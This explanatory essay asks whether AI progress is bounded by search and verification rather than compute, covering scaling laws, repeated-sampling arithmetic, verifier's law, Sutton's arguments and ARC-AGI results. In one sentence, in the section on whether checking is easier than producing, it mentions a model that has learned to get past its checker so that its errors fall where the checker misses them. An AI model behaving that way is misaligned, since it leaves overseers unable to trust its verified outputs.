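# Is AI progress limited by search and verification rather than by computing power?

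## What does it mean to say that search and checking limit AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improved over the past decade largely because developers trained them with more compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, run it or carry out experiments. Pure scaling is the view that larger models, more data and more compute are enough to keep progress going, with little other change in methods. Some researchers disagree, arguing that an AI system must also search among candidate solutions, interact with the world and check what works, and that progress now depends on how well systems do those things. The disagreement is hard to settle because searching and checking also use compute.

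### How developers make a language model

The argument mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. The result of pretraining is called a base model. Producing one takes billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

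Developers then refine the base model in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and each success makes similar attempts more likely. When an automatic check determines which attempts succeeded, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs in order to predict how much better a larger run would do. The most influential one takes its name from Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the company DeepMind. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, write it as

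L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. The two fractions shrink as N and D grow, but slowly. If α were 0.3, say, ten times the parameters would only halve the middle term. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and for a given number of operations the lowest loss comes from growing the model and the text at similar rates. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore goes into a model about ten times larger that trains on about ten times the text. Practitioners often use a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

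Regularities like this made pure scaling persuasive, because a company could forecast the gain from a larger training run before paying for it. The formula predicts loss but not whether the model will solve a particular problem, which is what much of the dispute is about.

### Where the compute goes

Training the models that an AI company releases can take less than a quarter of its spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments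 tend to leave chips idle more often.

Companies also need compute for inference, or running a finished model for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split between R&D and inference at roughly half and half. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

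Test-time compute is compute spent while a trained model works on a problem. Spending more of it, through longer reasoning or more attempts, can improve the model's answers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts searching over partial solutions and verifying them as test-time compute, and treats the problem as how to divide a fixed budget between a stronger base model and more work on each question.

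The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), adds that the later stages of training have started to overtake general pretraining as the most compute-intensive part. So "more compute" can now mean a bigger base model, more practice on problems, longer thinking or more experiments, and people who argue about its limits do not always mean the same thing by it.

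### Generators, verifiers and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose someone wants a program that returns the day of the week for any date, and has forty dates with known answers to test it on. The generator is a language model that writes versions of the program, and search is writing many versions to find a good one. The verifier is the forty tests and the software that runs them, and verification, or checking, is using them to judge a version. Interaction is when the model acts on something outside itself, observes the result and uses it in the next step. For example, a version might fail on 29 February 2000, and the model might read the error message and fix the leap-year rule. If the model wrote a thousand versions without seeing any test results, and the tests then filtered them, that would involve search and verification but no interaction.

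Other verifiers include proof checkers, laboratory experiments, other models and people. Any verifier can be wrong; for example, a program that merely stores the forty answers would pass every test. Search is attractive in the programming example because running the tests takes a fraction of a second, while writing the program takes much longer. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how hard a solution is to produce and how hard it is to check. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of a terrible designer who can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one.

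How far can repeated attempts go? Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. With p = 0.00001, that chance falls to about 1%, and it takes a hundred thousand attempts to bring it back to 63%. When p is small, the chance depends almost entirely on pk, the expected number of successes. Making the generator ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt therefore helps about as much as making ten times as many attempts.

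Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Predicting it requires the success rate p for each problem, because the average can mislead. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one on a fifth of its attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting 0.1 into the formula predicts 65% coverage after ten attempts. The actual coverage is about 45%, and it can never exceed 50%. Real benchmarks show a milder form of this effect. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined small models on 128 mathematics problems and found that on any single problem, the gap between the chance of success and 100% shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over the whole set, the gap shrank far more slowly, as a power law, because the models had a tiny p on some of the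 problems.

A model's training strongly affects p. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave several small models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems. Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of the problems, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

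Relying on coverage also assumes that somebody can pick out the correct attempt. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this ability as a separate resource. The generator supplies coverage, but picking the right attempt requires information about quality that generating a good attempt does not provide.

### Search within an answer, within training and within a research field

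Sampling a thousand programs is search within one answer. A long chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, is also search within one answer when the model tries an approach, notices a mistake and backtracks. A verifier for finished work may help little with this second kind of search. The forty tests can reject a complete program, but they don't show which of two half-written drafts deserves more effort. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* states formally that a verifier must provide information about intermediate steps to guide the choice among them.

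Training is also a search, through the possible settings of the model's parameters. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that developers specify an objective and "search the program space via gradient descent" for a network that does well on it. For a model to practise a task this way, Karpathy wrote, it must be possible to start a new attempt, to make a great many of them and to score each one automatically. In RLVR, the search within training consists of searches for answers, since the model learns from repeated attempts at the same problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) calls repeated sampling the backbone of the method. Repeated attempts at one user's question help only that user, whereas attempts during training can raise p for everyone who later asks something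 similar.

AI research also involves search and checking. A researcher proposes a new model design or mixture of training data, then checks it by training a model with the change and seeing whether it does better. Denain and Wu say this partly explains why final training runs make up a low share of spending, since companies at the frontier face many plausible directions and must spend heavily to learn which ideas work at scale. Genewein and colleagues list the growing effort needed to search through hypotheses among the reasons AI research may become harder as the field matures. In this kind of search, a shortage of checking may simply be a shortage of compute, because a large training run can be the only convincing test of an idea about large training runs.

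### Three readings of the claim

Someone who holds that search and checking limit progress may mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

On the strong reading, extra compute achieves little unless search and checking improve too. A fair test would add only pretraining compute and keep the search procedure and the verifier fixed. The strong reading would gain support if the larger models solved hardly any more problems, and would be wrong, at least over the range tested, if they solved many more. Genewein and colleagues come close to endorsing the strong reading when they write that putting more compute into brute-force search almost never works outside toy problems, that even chess is too hard for it, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. But they also say that better priors, meaning better initial guesses about where to look, make search more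 efficient, and a pretrained model is such a prior. If more pretraining raises p a hundredfold, the extra compute has made search a hundred times more efficient. A defender of the strong reading therefore has to show that the improvement came from something other than compute, such as a new algorithm or a better verifier.

On the complementary reading, which is more modest, each input is worth more when the others grow. The coverage formula fits this reading while pk is below one, because a better generator then raises the value of an extra attempt. Once pk is above one, success is already fairly likely, and a better generator makes further attempts less useful. Training and search should therefore reinforce each other on problems at the edge of a system's reach and substitute for each other on easy ones. This reading would gain support if splitting a budget between the inputs worked better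 than spending it all on one. It would lose support if, even on hard problems, extra attempts were worth no more with a good generator than with a poor one.

Roberts and colleagues carried out part of this test. They fitted scaling laws to 106 models of between 5 million and 901 million parameters, allowing about 6ND operations for training and about 2Nk, per token of output, for k attempts at a problem. They then compared combinations of model size, training text and number of attempts across eight tasks. The best choice was a model much smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model needs less computation for each attempt. Models they trained this way beat Chinchilla-style ones when both used the same amount of computation on attempts. This is decent evidence that decisions about training and search should be made together,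 although the models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were simple. The study has little bearing on the value of better checking, because pass@k assumes a perfect verifier.

On the domain reading, the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given moment, differs from one field to another. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By his criteria, a task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdicts have little noise, and solutions can be ranked by quality. A formal proof in mathematics meets most of these criteria. Medicine often meets few of them. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits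 the general population takes years. Toner observes that where grading is automatic, computing power becomes the main determinant of how long developers can train. Compute might therefore be the binding constraint in mathematics, because checking is quick and automatic, while in medicine it would be the trials.

The domain reading gains support if, given similar compute and effort, models improve quickly where software can grade their answers and slowly where it cannot. Compute and effort are hard to hold equal, since developers also favour coding because it sells and because they know it well. The reading would lose support if practice on mathematics and code made models much better at medicine or law, because the difficulty of checking answers in those fields would then matter less. Toner treats the extent of such spillover as an open question. Fields also do not divide neatly into checkable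 and uncheckable. Whether a chemical reaction yields a given substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes an experiment, whereas a poem written to strict constraints is easy to check against them even though it has no single right version. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual two-way split to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Some tasks are hard to verify only because each check is expensive, and a larger budget would help with those.

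## Why might search and checking matter more than computing power?

Several researchers have supplied parts of the case for search and checking, and they were not all arguing for the same conclusion. Put together, the case has four premises:

1. An AI system can get beyond what people have taught it only if it can tell for itself which of its outputs are right.
2. Human writing is running short as training material, so further improvement has to come from a system's own attempts.
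3. Checking an attempt is usually easier than producing a good one, so a system with an automatic check can learn from a very large number of attempts.
4. Extra compute achieves little without an efficient way to search.

### Sutton's verification principle

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, proposed a "verification principle" in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). It holds that a system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. If a system cannot tell whether it is working properly, people have to find and fix its errors, so it cannot grow larger than they can monitor and understand. Sutton had in mind projects such as Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Such a database might contain the statement that birds have wings, but the program had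 no way to check whether they do.

Sutton's examples of successful checking came from games. Many early chess programs relied on handwritten rules about what kind of move to make in each kind of position. The rules interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs became brittle. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead scored each possible move by searching through the positions that could follow from it. The search was its evidence that the move was good. But Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so where the search stopped, it applied a scoring function that people had tuned and the machine never tested.

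TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, also tested and improved its scoring function. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of the chance of winning towards its new one. If it rated a position at 60% and the next at 45%, it lowered its rating of the first. At the end of the game, it used the actual result instead of a new estimate. Both programs still took the rules of the game as given. A programmer can write down what every chess move does, but not whether a colleague will be in her office or how long the drive to work will take. Sutton complained that AI systems almost never checked assumptions like these last two.

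Language models fit the principle badly because they hold far more knowledge than people could monitor item by item, whereas Sutton had expected systems that rely on human correction to stay small. Pretraining tests whether a model has learned what people write, by comparing each prediction with the token that actually came next. Counting this as verification would reconcile language models with the principle, but a model that has absorbed a popular misconception would pass the test. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton answers that people make a language model's knowledge correct during post-training, and that developers then freeze it. So the principle looks too strong as a limit on how much a system can know, but more plausible as a limit on how far a system can correct and extend its knowledge without help.

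### *The Bitter Lesson* supports compute as well as search

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical methods defeated programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into using special features of the game to reduce the search their programs needed. This effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched at scale and learned by playing against themselves. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method that uses more computation overtakes it.

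Supporters of pure scaling often cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", but the essay names both search and learning as methods that seem to scale without limit. Opponents of pure scaling can therefore cite it too, but nothing in Sutton's history suggests that search could matter more than compute. In that history, search beats handwritten knowledge because computation keeps getting cheaper.

The essay counts against today's language models only if they rely on human knowledge much as the old chess programs did. Sutton now comes close to this view in the interview with Sequoia Capital, where he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He says that learning from the internet allowed them to use enormous amounts of computation, but that the internet is finite and will eventually limit them. The comparison with chess is imperfect because language models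 acquired their knowledge by learning, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, rather than having it written in by hand.

### Learning from experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, AI companies have used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. That data also lacks new theorems and technologies, because nobody has discovered them yet. Silver and Sutton write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no measurement. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, but they think data from systems' own interactions might get developers past the shortage fairly smoothly.

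According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs, started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, using a proof-checking program to test its steps, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker made the new proofs trustworthy and computing power made it possible to generate so many, so the example is poor evidence that either matters more than the other.

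Silver and Sutton also object to the way experts rate an AI system's advice before anyone has tried it, because such feedback keeps the system from discovering a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which depend on the results of an action. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and reported on its taste, rather than from an expert who read the recipe and predicted that the cake would be good. They add that a system that learned to match expert answers 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that getting beyond Newton took experiments.

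"Welcome to the Era of Experience" lists exam results, costs, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels among the many real-world measurements that could be used to reward AI agents. Few of these measurements are as quick or as clear as the result from a proof checker. An agent trying to reduce global warming would wait years for carbon dioxide levels to change, and could hardly tell how much of the change it had caused.

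Sutton calls synthetic data, which models can write to make up for the shortage of text, "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, and that human experts currently do this. The interviewer suggested using the training results to decide, and pointed out that several newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and fix them whenever cars behaved differently on real roads. Sutton added that any simulator is tiny compared with the world it imitates.

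This reply is good for cars and robots but weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker applies the same rules during and after training. Sutton accepts that games and formal proofs are special in this way, because the effect of each move or proof step is known in advance.

### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

Sutton returned to the subject in a 2026 talk, where he described scientific discovery as three steps, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*: a system produces different options, tests them, and keeps using the ones that work. Evolution and the scientific method both follow this pattern. In Sutton's view, ordinary generative AI carries out the first step but not the second. It can imitate good work or produce something new at random, but it cannot tell which of its new ideas are good, so they are lost.

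One could reply that RLVR already does all three. Repeated attempts supply the variation, an automatic verifier evaluates them, and training retains what worked. The fact that people supply the verifier doesn't undermine this reply, because people also supplied AlphaGo's goal of winning at Go, and Sutton counts AlphaGo as capable of true discovery. He also counts AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can test its code by running it. His talk is therefore aimed at models that never evaluate their own output, and most leading models now go through reinforcement learning and can use tools. The Decoder says it is an open question how far the approach can extend beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks.

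The remaining disagreement is mostly about retention. A language model's parameters do not change while people use it, so the model does not retain a discovery it makes for one user. Javed cites Cursor as an exception, because the company updates its code-completion model with data from many users at once. Updating a model after each example tends to destroy what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton thinks is curable. One proposed remedy is to let some parameters change quickly and others hardly at all. Another, called continual backprop, is itself a continuous search inside the network. It keeps adding units with random settings, and ordinary training determines which ones are useful.

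### Verifier's law: a law or an observation?

Verifier's law is the claim that AI learns most easily where checking is easy. Wei, who proposed it, also predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei's five criteria for easy verification are objective truth, speed, scalability, low noise and a continuous reward.

The proposed explanation is that a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and these conditions allow more adjustments, with more information in each. A model can receive 86 million results in a day if each check takes a second and a thousand can run at once, but only 120 in a year if each check takes a month and ten can run at once. The continuous reward matters because a model learns nothing from a test that it always fails. Guessing an encryption key fully meets the other four conditions, but a wrong guess gives no hint of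 whether the next should be higher or lower. Most benchmarks also mark each answer right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions produces a graded score.

Karpathy argues that AI can practise a task if it is resettable, efficient and rewardable. These conditions overlap with Wei's, but "resettable" is an addition. It means that each attempt can start afresh, as when a program retries the same test a thousand times. A negotiation can't be reset in this way because the other party remembers the last one. In a 2025 post that MarketNews reproduces, Karpathy reaches much the same conclusion as Wei, that the more verifiable a task is, the more amenable it is to automation.

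Wei supports the law by pointing out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence considerably. Suppose 95 of 100 well-known benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI solves 80% of those and 80% of the rest. Then 76 of the 80 solved benchmarks would be easy to verify, even though ease of verification had no effect on whether AI solved them.

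Wei's claim is also hard to test as worded. Wei says that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how verifiable the task is, but gives no scale for measuring either. If a checkable task stays unsolved, a defender can always say that it was impossible or that AI will solve it later. Wei also makes a firmer prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, but a defender could still explain away a failure by saying that the problem wasn't solvable. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs and mathematical constructions.

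According to a summary of a later talk, also on MarketNews, Karpathy has since said that what AI does well depends too on how much AI companies emphasise a task in training. The example in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* is chess, at which OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because of what the company had put into the training data. Chess was just as checkable before, so checkability alone doesn't explain the improvement. But companies choose which tasks to emphasise partly because they are checkable, so the two influences are hard to separate.

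For now, verifier's law is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis about training, with a known mechanism but weak statistical support. Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check beforehand, for example by preparing an answer key or writing thorough tests for a program. A lack of checking is therefore a temporary obstacle where someone can do that work.

### Is checking really easier than producing?

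Wei gives several cases in which checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Understanding someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing your own, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

Critics have found cases where a correct answer is easy to produce but hard to confirm. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes to get a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone given only that number has no comparably quick way to confirm this, short of finding the factors. It is also easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

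The usual reply is that the checker can ask for evidence along with the answer. Whoever made the large number can supply the two primes, and the checker can multiply them and quickly test that each is prime. Whoever wrote the program can explain why it stops, and if the explanation is too obscure, the checker can reject it and ask for a simpler program. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

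Asking for evidence works less well when the claim is that something is absent. An engineer can test a model's report of a security flaw by trying the attack. But a report that a program has no flaws covers every possible input, so no single demonstration can establish it. A formal proof sometimes can, if people have correctly specified what the program should do. Checking is even harder if the model has learned to get past the checker, because its errors can then fall where the checker is least likely to detect them.

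The essay is quick to write only because the writer has not made sure that every statement is true. Writing one in which every statement was known to be true would include the work of checking. Language models can very easily produce candidate answers, which may or may not be right. Where checking is slow, this objection weakens the hope that search will solve the problem, but it strengthens the claim that checking holds back progress.

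### What a perfect verifier leaves undone

Suppose that somebody does have a fast and perfect verifier. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search procedure that, given such a verifier, is as good as any other up to a constant factor. Levin's universal search runs every possible program side by side and gives shorter programs more time. A program ℓ bits long gets a share of about 1/2^ℓ of the running time. Whenever a program outputs a candidate, the verifier tests it, and the search ends when a candidate passes. If the best program for the problem needs t steps, including the check, the universal search needs at most about

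2^ℓ × t

steps, because the best program gets one step in every 2^ℓ. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the length of that program and stays the same however large the problem becomes. Multiplication is a fast check on the factors of a number, for example. Universal search is therefore already as fast a way of factoring very large numbers as any that people will ever discover, apart from the constant factor.

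Levin's universal search, which tries every possible program, is impractical because it can be slower than the right program by a factor that doubles with each bit of that program's length. For a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a dozen characters of text, the factor is roughly 10^30. On a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, the search could take 40,000 years to find an answer that the right program would produce in a single step. Useful programs are usually far longer than 100 bits.

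Now suppose a trained model suggests the programs, and each suggestion is right with probability q. The search then takes about t/q steps on average, if wrong suggestions take no longer to run and test than the right one. If q is one in a million, the factor multiplying t falls from 10^30 to 10^6, and a computer can finish a previously hopeless search in an afternoon. The verifier is the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from the generator.

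Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force search fails outside toy problems. They make a similar point about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains in intelligence. They add that more compute is known to help little with NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. People usually handle these problems with rules of thumb and accept a good solution instead of the best one.

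A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 35, and a program with a thousand times more compute can look only about two moves further ahead. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At its best, it cuts the number of positions to roughly the square root, which doubles the depth a program can reach with the same compute. A better scoring function also helps, because it lets the program judge a position without playing it out. Deep Blue had both enormous computing power and good ways of using it, which is why Sutton could present it as a victory for massive search while Genewein and colleagues list chess among the cases where brute force fails.

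Their other sources of efficiency include surrogate models, which replace calculations that need a lot of computing with approximations that need little. They also note that a large pretrained model can store solutions that earlier searches took a lot of computing to find, so later searches don't have to start from scratch. Some of these improvements require a new idea, while others come largely from more training.

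Estimates of progress over the past decade give a rough comparison of the contributions from compute and better methods. Each year, better hardware multiplied the compute available per dollar by about 1.5, and rising investment multiplied spending on hardware by about 2.5, so total compute grew by a factor of about 3.75. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, so they contributed nearly as much as additional compute. The figure for algorithms covers training efficiency in general, not just search, and researchers needed compute for the experiments that led to those algorithms. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the pure scaling view, which holds that methods matter little. The growth in compute also contributed too much to support the premise that compute achieves little without better search.

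## What have sceptics of pure scaling predicted, and what happened?

Sceptics of pure scaling agree that large pretrained models lack something, but they disagree about what. Their warnings also tend to combine two claims. The first is that pretraining alone would never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and the second is that progress would therefore slow down. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because developers might quickly find what is missing.

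### Chollet and Knoop: new ideas

The AI researcher François Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles is little help.

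Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize competition with Chollet, said in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." He expected an outsider to win the prize. Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark this October. Nobody can check Chollet's claim, because it depends on what researchers would have done otherwise.

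The claim about scale was easier to check, and for several years results on the puzzles supported it. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5, a far larger model, reached only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%.

Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but GPT-4.5 shows that size alone had not been enough, and the change came from reinforcement learning and long reasoning at the time of use. The result therefore supported the first claim, about pretraining, but counted against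 the second, about a slowdown. Chollet maintained the first claim, writing in the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

Knoop said in June 2025 that ideas, and no longer compute, were holding AI back, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize's Mike Knoop* (2025). He noted that o3 had improved much more in mathematics and coding than in legal reasoning. He also predicted that companies' scores would diverge within 12 to 24 months as each trained its models for different fields. The leading companies' scores on the ARC tests have instead converged, but scores close to 100% cannot differ by much, and the period his prediction covers runs until June 2027.

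### How the later ARC tests fell

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after a method in which a system proposes a solution, tests it, and uses the errors to revise it. The example grids are an imperfect verifier, because a rule can fit every example and still fail on the new grid.

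Refinement worked much better with a stronger generator. By late December 2025, the startup Poetiq had scored 75% on the public puzzles, at under $8 per puzzle, by building its own reasoning procedure around OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

*ARC Prize 2025* still concluded that the leading models' reasoning depended on how well their training had covered the subject. The next test, described in Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), *ARC-AGI-3*, was meant to expose this dependence by replacing the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time.

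In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reported. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September.

Part of that jump came from the harness, the software that passes each observation to the model and keeps its records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, at a total cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, at a cost of about $19,000. According to a comment by intenex on the forum Hacker News, ARC Prize estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored around 30% with such a harness. So Astra was much better than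 Sol with either harness.

Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none", when its hidden reasoning was preserved. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. So on these games, keeping track of earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

Chollet wrote in February 2026 that he expected the test to last about a year, or less if companies aimed at it directly. It lasted about six months. The same Hacker News thread quotes him as saying that progress was about twice as fast as he had expected and that its speed "will surprise a lot of people".

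ARC Prize had also expected AI to still need many more actions than people, even once it could finish the games. At its maximum reasoning setting, with hidden reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This matters for the argument about search because a system that tried random moves until something worked would have used far more actions.

The scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

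| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

GPT-6.2's score of 100% again depends on preserved reasoning. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model scored 70.3% in the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

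### Did program search win?

Chollet has long favoured program search, in which a system looks for a short program that reproduces the examples it is given. Many of the systems that did well on ARC-AGI-3 work this way, with a language model writing the programs.

The clearest case is *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their harness, Schema, makes a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema, using the same parameters. Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went badly, with more reasoning, and kept the better score, which inflates the result somewhat. It is still good evidence that organised search and checking can get far more out of an existing model.

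Other systems on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also use the record of play as a verifier. Retrodict must show that a proposed rule would have predicted the earlier frames before it can make another move. Tycho, another of these systems, solved all the public games for $2,986.

But two months after Schema, Astra came close to a perfect score without any such scaffolding. It invented its own shorthand for the objects and rules of each game and used it to plan. A better harness and a better model achieved nearly the same result, which fits the complementary reading of the argument better than the strong one.

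The prize competition shows a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Winners must release their systems as open source and run them offline, which rules out the big companies' models. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to adapting to each puzzle at test time. On ARC-AGI-3 the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team's earlier entry, which won a milestone prize in June, was a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

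Knoop can fairly say that an entrant from outside the big companies won. But GPT-5.6 had already scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, without being subject to the competition's limits.

### LeCun and Marcus: world models and symbols

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack a world model. By this he means an internal model that predicts what would happen after each possible action, so that a system can plan by comparing the results. In 2023 he supported this with some arithmetic. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

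(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of e = 0.001 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is free of errors about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000. This calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models can backtrack.

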